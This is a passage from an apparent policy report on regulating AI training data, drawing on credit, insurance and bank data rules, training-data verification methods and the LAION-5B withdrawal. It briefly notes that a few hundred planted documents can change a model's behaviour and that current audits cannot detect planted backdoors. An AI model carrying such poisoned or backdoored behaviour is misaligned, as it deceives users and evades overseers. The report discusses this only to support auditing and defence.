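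Health authorities can also identify individual records, so they can exclude a patient who has opted out or trace a result back to a particular volunteer. But a data holder that no longer needs to know who the patients are doesn't have to collect extra information just to honour opt-outs. On the web, no register connects a woman to her account of her cancer, which may appear under a nickname on a forum and without any name on three sites that copied it.

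European authorities could stop sales of medicines tested by GVK because each medicine needed an authorisation, and the application identified the studies behind it. General AI models usually reach the public without a comparable approval. If an inspector discovered that a data vendor had invented its doctors' credentials, no authority would have a list of the models trained on that vendor's answers. The public summaries required in Europe wouldn't provide one, since developers can leave most private datasets unnamed. A confidential register of each model's main data suppliers would let a regulator trace the affected products, much as the European Medicines Agency did, even without mandatory approval before release.

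## Credit, insurance and banking: separate rules for data and for models

Since the 1970s, American law has regulated the records that lenders buy about people separately from the decisions based on those records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the records, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 governs the decisions and therefore any model used to help make them. Insurance and banking regulators also have rules about data, though they often tie them more closely to models. Most of these rules concern the data used to assess a customer with a model, not the data used to train it. The two overlap in finance because companies build scoring models from old customer records.

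### The credit file and the lending decision

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on most American adults. Banks and debt collectors send them records of loans and late payments, and the bureaus sell reports to lenders, insurers, landlords and employers.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. It may sell a report only for a permitted purpose, such as assessing a loan application, so it has to know who its customers are. Data vendors would have to know the same under the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues. A lender that rejects someone because of a report must notify them. As the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told the Senate Commerce Committee, the notice explains that the person can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. These duties don't depend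 on which scoring model the lender uses.

Suing over bad data alone is difficult, however. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion had marked the files of 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages in federal court for the misleading alerts, because a wrong entry that nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete harm. Private lawsuits over flawed training data could meet the same obstacle, so an American rule on datasets might depend heavily on a public enforcer.

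The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender can discriminate even when its data is accurate, for example by using a scoring model that penalises zip codes where mostly Black families live. Lawyers call this "disparate impact", which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains as harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral.

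In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) decided that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. It adopted its proposal unchanged, effective 21 July, after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The accuracy rules for credit files can't make up for the lost protection, because correcting a file doesn't change how a model treats a zip code.

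The Act's regulations also contain an early rule about training data. A scoring system may use an applicant's age as a predictor only if its developer built it from data on people who applied for credit reasonably recently, including both good and bad risks. The lender must also revalidate the system periodically. The rule makes suitable training data one requirement for a sound model, so a company that merely stored outdated applications would not break it.

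### From a wrong entry to a new score

Suppose a card issuer records a missed payment in the file of a woman who shares a name with the real debtor. Her credit score falls, and a lender refuses her a car loan. Prompted by the lender's notice, she orders her credit report, finds the entry and disputes it with the credit bureau.

The credit bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the card issuer and usually 30 days to finish investigating. The issuer finds that the debt belongs to someone else, so it must send the correction to every national bureau that received the wrong entry. If nobody could verify the entry, the credit bureau would have to delete it. When the nurse applies to another lender, the same scoring formula, applied to the corrected file, produces a score of 688.

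Nobody had to change the model. But if the scoring company had used an archived copy of her file to develop a formula, her dispute would not correct that copy. One mistake among millions of files would hardly affect the formula, but the same mistake in every file from one lender could affect it noticeably.

Scores can also be wrong because of errors in the calculation rather than in the underlying data. In spring 2022, a coding error led Equifax to miscalculate some of the figures that go into credit scores. Almost 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more, although their credit reports had not changed. Recalculating a sample of scores would have revealed the problem, but checking the reports against lenders' records would not.

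### How accurate the files are

An outsider reading a credit file usually can't tell whether a debt belongs to the person named in the file, so for a study it published in 2012, the FTC had people check their own reports. Participants disputed the errors they found, and FICO, the main American credit-scoring company, calculated what their scores would be without those errors. Researchers then compared the original reports with the ones the credit bureaus issued after the disputes.

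In an FTC study of 1,001 volunteers, 26% identified at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 5% had errors that could mean worse terms for loans or insurance, according to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*. If 200 million Americans have credit files, 5% is ten million people. Slides on the Utah Legislature's website use the same study to argue that 97.8% of reports are materially accurate, since only 2.2% contained an error that could change the price of credit. The figures are compatible because each person can have three reports, so errors in 2.2% of reports could affect up to 6.6% of people. An accuracy standard for training data would likewise need to specify whether it measures errors per document or per person described.

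Annual complaints to the CFPB about all financial products rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting, and 5.1 million of those were about the three main credit bureaus. The most common issue was incorrect information. Companies closed about 2.1 million of the reporting complaints they received (40%) with non-monetary relief, such as a correction.

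Complaints can rise much faster than errors in files, because one person can complain about four companies in a single session, and credit-repair firms and AI tools now generate complaints in bulk. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, and one credit bureau made over 90% of those returns. Some of the relief may also have come from deleting correct entries that nobody could verify in time. Only another study with a proper sample could show whether accuracy has improved since 2012.

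The credit bureaus' handling of disputes is easier to assess. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) examined complaints from January 2024 to June 2025. About 90% of each bureau's complainants said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it, but Equifax confirmed this in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Experian's figure roughly matched what consumers reported. The bureaus sent some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times, and by the end of the period all three took over 50 days on average to respond. In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for failures that included investigating disputes poorly, and sued Experian over similar allegations.

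Enforcement also depends on who is in government. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the CFPB's complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB has also proposed raising the threshold for supervising reporting companies, now $7 million in annual receipts, so that it would supervise fewer of the smaller ones.

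More than fifty years of regulation have given Americans a way to find and correct errors in their credit files. Few people whose data is in an AI training dataset have an equivalent. The law has been less successful at preventing errors. The credit bureaus' customers are mostly lenders, so people harmed by a mistake can't take their business elsewhere. People in scraped datasets have even less influence, and most don't know which datasets they are in.

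### Colorado's rules on outside data

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through either "external consumer data and information sources" or the algorithms and predictive models that use them. For life insurance, the regulations define these sources to include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership and court records when they supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors.

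The law's definition of unfair discrimination has three parts. The data or model must correlate with a protected characteristic such as race or disability, its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic, and that outcome must exceed the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer could therefore defend a price difference by showing that it reflects a difference in expected claims.

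Colorado's governance regulation requires covered insurers to keep an inventory of their external data and models, document material changes, explain how they choose vendors, and test for unfair discrimination. It first applied to life insurers in 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. The inventory requirement is close to a dataset-level rule, since an insurer can break it even if its prices are fair. Whether an insurer violates the ban on discrimination depends on how it uses the data.

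A 2023 draft regulation set out how life insurers would test for racial disparities. Insurers rarely know applicants' race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates between racial groups, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would trigger further tests of the external data. For example, if an insurer approved 88% of white applicants and 81% of comparable Black applicants, it would have to examine which variables contributed to the gap. The draft set a similar 5% threshold for differences in premiums.

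Estimates of race can be wrong for many individuals and still reveal a difference between large groups, though the errors would usually make the gap look smaller than it is. An outcome test also needs the model's decisions, so nobody could run one on purchase records that no insurer had used. This is a good reason to keep an outcome test alongside any rule about data.

### Registering the vendors

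Insurers often buy data and models from companies that insurance regulators don't supervise. If an insurer lacks information about a vendor's product, regulators can't get it from the insurer, as Mondaq's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* explains. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft rules for states to adopt, has therefore proposed overseeing vendors directly.

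NAIC's draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) covers products used in functions that directly affect consumers, including pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing and fraud detection. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote this first draft, according to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting (NAIC, 2025). Vendors would have to register with state insurance departments before insurers used their data or models, as Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* describes. They would also make annual attestations, give regulators access and report material changes. Insurers would remain responsible for the data and models they bought.

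In *NAIC's Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes*, Carlton Fields expects these duties to be unpopular. Vendors have reason to worry about trade secrets, although the draft promises to safeguard intellectual property. The life insurers' trade association, the ACLI, argues in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) that a compulsory framework is unnecessary because an existing NAIC bulletin on AI already gives guidance on outside systems and data. But that bulletin is addressed to insurers, so it doesn't solve the problem of information that only the vendor has.

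Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that, by 23 March 2026, the working group still planned to require registration but was considering narrower triggers and requirements. The group's chair had predicted in December that comments would continue through much of 2026. Even a final NAIC text would bind vendors only in states that adopted it.

States already license some suppliers of insurance data. Advisory organisations, such as Verisk's Insurance Services Office, pool claims records from many insurers and estimate what future claims will cost. A small insurer that covers 50 bakeries can't estimate the risk of a bakery fire from its own records, so it starts from the pooled estimate and adds its expenses and profit. In most states, an advisory organisation needs a licence and files its estimates with regulators, who can examine the organisation. States also watch for collusion,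 because pooling gives competitors a chance to coordinate prices.

This is a useful precedent for regulating a data supplier as well as its customers. But advisory organisations receive claims records directly from insurers, under standard reporting plans, so an odd figure is fairly easy to trace. A vendor of shopping or location data may have bought the data from brokers who bought it from app developers. With registration, a regulator would know which vendor to ask about an odd figure, but the vendor might not know where it came from.

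### Banks' risk data

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks couldn't quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed. Different subsidiaries kept records in incompatible systems. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239.

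The Basel Committee's "Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting" sets out 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for supervisors. A bank should be able to produce accurate, complete and timely risk data in a crisis as well as in normal times. Specialists in data and computing should independently validate its processes, separately from its auditors. The principles also cover the bank's main risk models. They come close to a rule for datasets, because a bank can fail to meet them by keeping unreliable records, even if it never loses money as a result.

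The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. A-Team Insight's *BCBS Says Bank Compliance with Risk Aggregation Principles is Unsatisfactory* reports that only one fully complied when supervisors assessed them after the deadline. *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* reports that three fully complied at the end of 2017, but the Basel Committee (2020) found that a year later every bank had more work to do. In the latest count, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that two of 31 banks fully complied, using data from June 2022. No principle was fully met by every bank.

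Those counts make banks look worse than they are, because a bank must meet all 11 principles to be counted. If each bank had an independent 80% chance of meeting each principle, only two or three of the 31 would meet them all. Most ratings in 2022 were "largely compliant" or better. Some ratings fell after 2019, which the committee thinks may partly reflect more intrusive inspections. Still, progress was slow. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites an analysis in which the average rating rose by only 0.03 on a four-point scale between 2019 and 2022.

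The Basel Committee blames old and fragmented computer systems, underfunded projects and inattentive boards for banks' problems with risk data. Its *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that tracing data from its origin to its final use remains a challenge, but gives no new count of compliant banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) still found insufficient progress in 2025 and has an escalation process that can end in periodic penalty payments. American regulators have already imposed fines. Citigroup paid $400 million in 2020 over failings that included poor data governance, and about $136 million more in 2024 for not fixing its problems fast enough.

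AI developers would find it harder than banks to document where their data came from. Banks create many of their own records, have permanent supervisors and lose money when they misjudge a loan, yet most large banks had not fully complied six years after the deadline. If a law demanded complete provenance records from AI developers within a year or two, many would probably comply only partly. Regulators would need graded ratings and firm deadlines for fixing specific defects, or they would have to choose between punishing everyone and ignoring the rule.

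### Data as part of model validation

American bank regulators also address data within their guidance on models. Their main guidance on model risk, SR 11-7 (2011), called for rigorous assessment of the quality and relevance of the data used to build a model. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

Under the new guidance, banks should consider data at several points. Testing a model may include critically assessing whether its data is good enough and relevant. Validation, which normally takes place before a bank first uses a model, includes examining why the developers selected that data. Later monitoring includes checking whether the data is still relevant. A bank that buys a model should try to understand the vendor's development data, though the guidance acknowledges that the vendor may keep it secret. Banks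 should also consider whether several models rely on the same data, since a flaw in it could affect them all.

This approach works well for a mortgage model trained only on loans from years of rising house prices. A validator could notice the gap in the data and test the model on loans from a downturn. The gap explains why the model might fail, and the test measures how badly. A separate certificate for the loan records might confirm only that each record was accurate.

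However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. They plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

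### Limiting data like financial risk

Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, propose borrowing a different idea from finance. Investors balance the expected return of a portfolio against its risk, and bank supervisors limit how much risk a bank may take. Under the proposal, which first appeared in December 2025, a company would choose the mix of training data that gives the best model performance without exceeding a regulator's risk cap. The risk of a mix *w* is

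σ(*w*) = α*F*(*w*) + β*P*(*w*) + γ*R*(*w*).

*F* measures how unequally the trained model performs for different groups. *P* measures defects in the data, such as missing consent records, uncertain licences or a high risk of identifying people. *R* measures how much the model's performance changes under modest shifts in conditions, such as newer data. Each runs from 0 to 1. The regulator sets the weights α, β and γ, as well as the cap.

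Suppose a lender trains a credit model on payment records and on data about how people use their phones. The payment records score 0.1 on all three measures, *F*, *R* and *P*. The phone data scores 0.2 for *F* and *R* but 0.8 for *P*, because the broker can't show that people consented. If the three measures are weighted equally, the payment records have a risk of 0.1 and the phone data 0.4. In their illustrations, Yalta and Yalta average the sources' scores, weighted by each source's share of the mix. If the phone data's share is *s*, the total risk is 0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.4*s*. Under a cap of 0.25, the phone data can make up at most 50% of the mix.

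| α, β, γ | Risk of the phone data | Largest share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.32 | 68% |

The choice of weights can therefore double the amount of questionable data a lender may use. Yalta and Yalta would base the weights on the institution's expected costs under existing law and penalties, so the weights would change with enforcement. When the CFPB stopped treating disparate impact as illegal, the expected legal cost of unequal lending fell, which means α should fall too, even though the harm to borrowers stayed the same.

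The proposal also includes a simpler index, modelled on banks' risk-weighted assets, in which regulators set one weight for each type of data. Banking regulators can compare their weights with long records of loan losses, and they still make mistakes. European banks could treat Greek government bonds as risk-free when calculating capital, but private holders lost more than half the bonds' face value in 2012. Regulators setting weights for training data would have no comparable record of the losses each type causes.

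Another difficulty is that *F* and *R* depend on the trained model, and only *P* comes from the data alone. A company would have to train and test a model on each mix of data it considered, which is cheap for a small credit model but very expensive for a large language model. Replacing the model could also change the score of an unchanged dataset, so the overall cap regulates the data and the model together.

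Other parts of the proposal would work better as rules about data. Regulators could ban some categories of data, limit the share of others, or stop a company from relying too heavily on one supplier. Yalta and Yalta define shares by what the training program actually samples and require companies to log those shares. An inspector could then see how often a model trained on each source, including any files the developer repeated.

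The framework's only examples so far are invented, and they contain errors. For a telephone company that offers credit, Yalta and Yalta report a risk of 0.081 against a cap of 0.10, but their own formula and figures give about 0.023. With those figures, even a dataset entirely in the riskiest category would score only 0.07 and pass, so the example doesn't show that the cap would restrict anything. Limits on shares of a dataset would also miss some of the most serious problems in web-scale data, because a few hundred planted documents are a negligible share of a pre-training dataset.

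## Proving which data a model was trained on

A developer required to log its training data can falsify the log. It could get a certificate for 20,000 licensed stories, train on those stories and a folder of pirated novels, and show customers only the certificate. A rule on datasets therefore constrains a model only if someone can verify that the developer trained it on the declared data and nothing else.

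Shen and colleagues point out that ruling out other data is much harder, because a tester has to know what to look for. Anyone with the stories can compare how the model handles them with how it handles similar text, but nobody can run that comparison on a folder they don't know exists. A few hundred planted documents can change a model's behaviour, and an inspector who confirmed 99.9% of Olmo 3's pre-training documents would still leave almost four million unchecked.

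### Membership inference

Models usually predict text better if they have trained on it. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a particular item was in the training data. For a text of *n* tokens, the tester calculates the model's loss,

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The simplest test counts an item as training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

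But some text can have a low loss because it is easy to predict, such as a routine weather report that resembles thousands of others. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore used a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed loss is for models trained with the item and models trained without it. They also argued that researchers should judge a test by how many training items it finds while wrongly flagging no more than about 0.1% of other items. By this standard, their test was ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

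The false-positive rate matters because owners often have many works to test. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles that a developer never used, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 of them. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers an add-on that limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged items. With a limit of 10%, a list of 100 flagged articles could still contain about ten that the developer never used.

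In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can measure the false-positive rate of these attacks on a commercial model. A publisher would need versions of the model trained without its articles, but it doesn't know what else was in the training data, and each version would cost as much as a full training run.

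Researchers have tried comparing training texts with articles published after the model's training cutoff, because the model can't have trained on those articles. But newer articles differ in other ways. In one comparison that Zhang and colleagues criticise, the training texts dated from before 2017 and the others from after January 2023, so a program could separate many of them by looking for "2023". *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a 2024 study removed such differences, most tests did no better than guessing. Large models often process each pre-training document only once or a few times, so a single document leaves little trace.

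Unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison. Other sites quote and summarise a published article, so a model may predict it better than the draft without having trained on the article itself. Near-copies cause similar confusion. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flagged items that merely resembled training data. A developer could discredit an auditor's test in court by showing how often it wrongly flagged similar items.

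### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference pools the results for many items, since a signal too weak to identify one article may become clear across thousands. It tests whether the model responds differently to the suspect dataset than to a comparison set it never trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) explains that the test can give false positives if the two sets differ in any other way. One version counts a *p*-value below 0.1 as a detection, so even with a perfect comparison set, up to one in ten innocent developers would be wrongly accused.

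Rossi and colleagues found a way to make a fair comparison set for some kinds of data. Code repositories and technical forums contain many random strings, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. An auditor can generate unlimited new strings in the same format and check whether the model favours the real ones. The team tested this on two families of open models whose training data is public and reported no false positives. The method would work well for software but not for poems, which contain no such strings.

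*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, May 2026) looks inside the model instead, using accidental associations in a dataset. For example, the word "exam" might appear mostly with fear in one collection of comments labelled by emotion, and mostly with sadness in another. The auditor trains a reference model on the suspect dataset alone, measures how strongly the reference model and the audited model link thousands of keywords to each label, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of results.

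The team trained a 14-million-parameter model in 27 configurations, using single datasets, whole groups of datasets, and groups with one dataset left out. The groups covered emotions, medical abstracts and the native language of people writing in English. Given one case where the model had been trained on a dataset and one where it had not, idSCD scored the first higher about 98% of the time for emotions, 95% for medicine and 91% for native language, compared with 50% for guessing.

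These models were classifiers less than a thousandth the size of many chatbots, and the method needs access to a model's parameters. The medical datasets also suited the method, because the team had made them by splitting one collection into distinct topics. When Gobeajă and colleagues split each emotion dataset randomly and trained a model on each half, both halves left nearly the same signature. This is a more serious problem for legal use, because a developer with a licence for one half could appear to have used the other. The team warns that the results are "statistical evidence rather than definitive proof", especially in legal and compliance settings.

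Researchers are also working on tests to show that a model was not trained on a dataset, and *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) describes one. But each test needs a particular dataset to check, so it can't establish that a developer used nothing outside its declared list.

### Canaries and other marks

Owners can solve the comparison problem by planning for it before they publish. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later measures the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives that could have been drawn. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss. With *N* possible numbers, its chance of ranking among the *k* lowest losses is therefore at most *k*/*N*. With a billion possible numbers,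 the chance of ranking in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million.

The publisher can combine weaker results. Suppose it marks 50 articles with independent numbers. By chance, about five of the real numbers should rank in the best 10% of their alternatives. The probability that 15 or more would do so by chance is about 1 in 13,500.

The calculation holds only if the publisher chose the numbers at random before the developer trained the model. Depositing them with an independent party beforehand would stop the publisher from picking convenient numbers later. The publisher must also disclose every test it ran, since someone who tests 100 models has 100 chances of getting a positive result by coincidence. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate a loss, and a developer can delete the canaries before training. A positive result shows that the model trained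 on the number, but the developer may have found it in a copy on another website rather than on the publisher's own.

Owners can also add watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in text or images that a later test can detect. Extraction needs no preparation. It involves getting the model to reproduce a passage, as GEMA did with song lyrics, and is strong evidence when the passage is long and distinctive. But Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word without those exact passages being in the training data, so an investigator should also look for overlapping fragments and near-copies.

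### Checking the training records

Outside tests can't rule out undeclared data, so an auditor needs the developer's records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a procedure called proof-of-training-data:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item and combines the hashes into a single seed. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Any change to the data would produce a different order, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset later that fits the finished model.
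2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters.
3. The auditor receives the data, code and checkpoints, and tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that came just before it. Models remember recent data best, so checkpoints that the developer made up fail this test.
4. The auditor repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results, allowing for small differences between computers.

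When run on 1% of the data, the memorisation tests used about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. Repeating parts of the training required additional computing power. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The memorisation effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters than in smaller ones.

The procedure is good at exposing invented checkpoints and data that the developer declared but didn't use. Undeclared data is harder to find, because the auditor can't test whether the model memorized files the auditor doesn't know about. In one experiment, secretly adding 5% more data from a different source to one stretch of training caused a suspicious jump in the parameters, and repeating that stretch confirmed the problem. But if a developer added less, and hid it in one of 18 stretches without causing a visible jump, an auditor who repeated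 three at random would have at most a one in six chance of choosing the right one. Those repeats would take about a sixth of the computation used in the original training.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or other online training, because the developer can't hash data the model hasn't produced yet.

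Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn have since made exact replay possible (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). Computers round numbers as they add them, so chips that add in a different order get slightly different results. The team fixed the order of every calculation and every piece of data, so anyone can repeat a step of their model's pre-training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same parameters. If the developer had added an undeclared document to that step, the results would not match.

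The model has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Supporting exact replay made training about five times slower than an optimised standard method on the same 48 chips. Repeating the whole run on one such chip would take more than two years, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each. If a developer had hidden data in 100 steps, checking 1,000 steps at random would catch it about 71% of the time. If it had altered only one step, the chance of catching it would be about 1.2%.

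Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model needed roughly 300 times as much computing power by the usual estimate, and a fivefold slowdown at that scale would be very expensive. Even a perfect replay would leave synthetic data as a loophole.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

Commercial developers may refuse to show anyone their data or parameters. A zero-knowledge proof lets them prove a statement about secret information without revealing that information. In principle, a developer could prove that a particular training program, run on a dataset with a particular hash, produced a particular model. This would rule out undeclared data in that training run.

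Proving every training step takes too long to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving all of OPEN-1B's steps would take over two years, and each of them would be far harder to prove than a VGG-11 step.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove only a model's test score, not which data it was trained on. The developer first commits to a model, which prevents it from substituting another. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest they tested, proofs of the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking them took under half a second.

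The method could still help with canaries, because a publisher could get a loss it can trust without seeing the model. At 131 seconds per proof, comparing the real number with 999 alternatives would take about a day and a half. If the model had not been trained on the canary, the real number would have at most a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss.

*ZKPROV* (2025) instead proves that a model's dataset came from approved sources, without proving the training computation. This makes it more practical for language models, but the proof can't by itself show that the developer trained on no other data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data.

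Some secure chips can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement identifying its code. If the program also records a hash of each file it loads, the signed statement can tie the declared data to the finished model. This should take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip doesn't have to prove each operation. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that the developer didn't train the model further on other machines. The chips are also vulnerable to people with physical access to them. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from servers in their possession, and large developers often control their own servers.

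### Use, permission and influence

Even conclusive proof that a developer used a work doesn't show that it broke the law. The publisher's canaries would give the same result whether the developer had scraped the articles or licensed them. Determining whether the use was legal takes contracts, purchase records and sometimes a court ruling on fair use. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) similarly treat an AI-generated image's origin and its maker's permission as different claims that need different evidence. They also want stronger evidence for a public accusation than for a decision to investigate.

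A positive test also doesn't show that the data made the model better or more dangerous. A model may memorise a random nine-digit number that has no effect on any useful answer. It may also improve at mathematics after training on a thousand algebra lessons, with no detectable trace of any one lesson. To measure influence directly, researchers have to train comparable models with and without the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with hazardous biology. A court may want to know whether a model benefited from unlawful data before it decides what remedy to impose on the developer.

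### What an inspector could do now

Financial auditors face a similar problem with undeclared items. They check that recorded sales are genuine by looking for matching invoices. To find missing debts, they start outside the accounts, for example with suppliers' statements and later payments, and check whether the accounts include them. A regulator with access to a developer's logs, storage and staff could likewise verify the declared training data and look for undeclared data, without waiting for better cryptography.

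| Starting point | Compare it with | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The declared list of datasets | Logs of the files that training programs read | Declared data that the developer never used |
| The same file logs | The declared list | A folder missing from the list |
| Vendors' own records of sales | The declared list | Purchased data that the developer left out |
| Records of chip use | The computing power that the declared training should need | An undeclared training run |
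| The hash of the released model | The hash of the last recorded checkpoint | Further training on other data |

Records of chip use would expose only large omissions. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous knowledge with 300 million tokens, about 0.005% of Olmo 3's pre-training tokens, and a restarted job could easily waste more computing power than training on that many tokens requires. File logs are better for finding small datasets, if nobody can edit them. The developer could send the regulator a hash of each day's logs, which would reveal nothing about the data but expose later changes to the logs.

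An American court has allowed copyright owners suing OpenAI to inspect its training data, but Shen and colleagues warn that a search for exact phrases can miss paraphrases, translations and even text with typing errors. Inspectors should therefore also search by meaning, and ask engineers where particular files came from. They can explain innocent gaps, such as the scattered files in the Swiss Apertus project, and may know about data that the logs omit.

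Auditors aim for reasonable assurance and don't guarantee that every entry is correct. A dataset inspector could likewise miss a small file that one engineer copied from a memory stick. Hiding a major source would be much harder, because the developer would have to falsify several sets of records and rely on everyone who bought, cleaned or loaded the data to stay silent.

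## Withdrawing unlawful datasets and deleting models built on them

An inspector who finds unlawful data in a developer's files has to get it out of use. The developer's copy is easy to delete, but other people may have copied the dataset, and models trained on it work just as well without the files.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the list of links and descriptions in Robert Kneschke's copyright case, was used in training Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, researchers found that some of its links led to child sexual abuse material. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes hundreds of known images of this kind from a wide range of sites.

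Possessing such images is a crime, so the researchers had to find them without looking at them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) started with links that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe. A program called PhotoDNA calculated a fingerprint of each image and compared it with those of known abuse images. This kind of fingerprint barely changes when someone resizes a picture, unlike the hash on a dataset certificate. Child-protection organisations, whose staff may lawfully view the material, then confirmed matches where they could.

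LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and asked users to delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version after comparing the dataset with links and fingerprints from its partners and removing 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Stanford had found. Fortune (2023) put the original at about 5.8 billion images, so about one link in 2.6 million was on the partners' lists, far too few for a random sample like China's to find reliably. The cleaned version may still link to abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

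The new release did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of illegal images in public chats before the Stanford report. Checking image fingerprints before publishing the dataset would have been far easier than recalling it.

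Models trained on the data also stayed available. Stanford had identified an early, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. It remained on Hugging Face until the day before the cleaned dataset was released, more than eight months after Stanford's report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, which removed the model, called this a planned retirement of old research models. Thiel wanted distributors to withdraw other "tainted models", but nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

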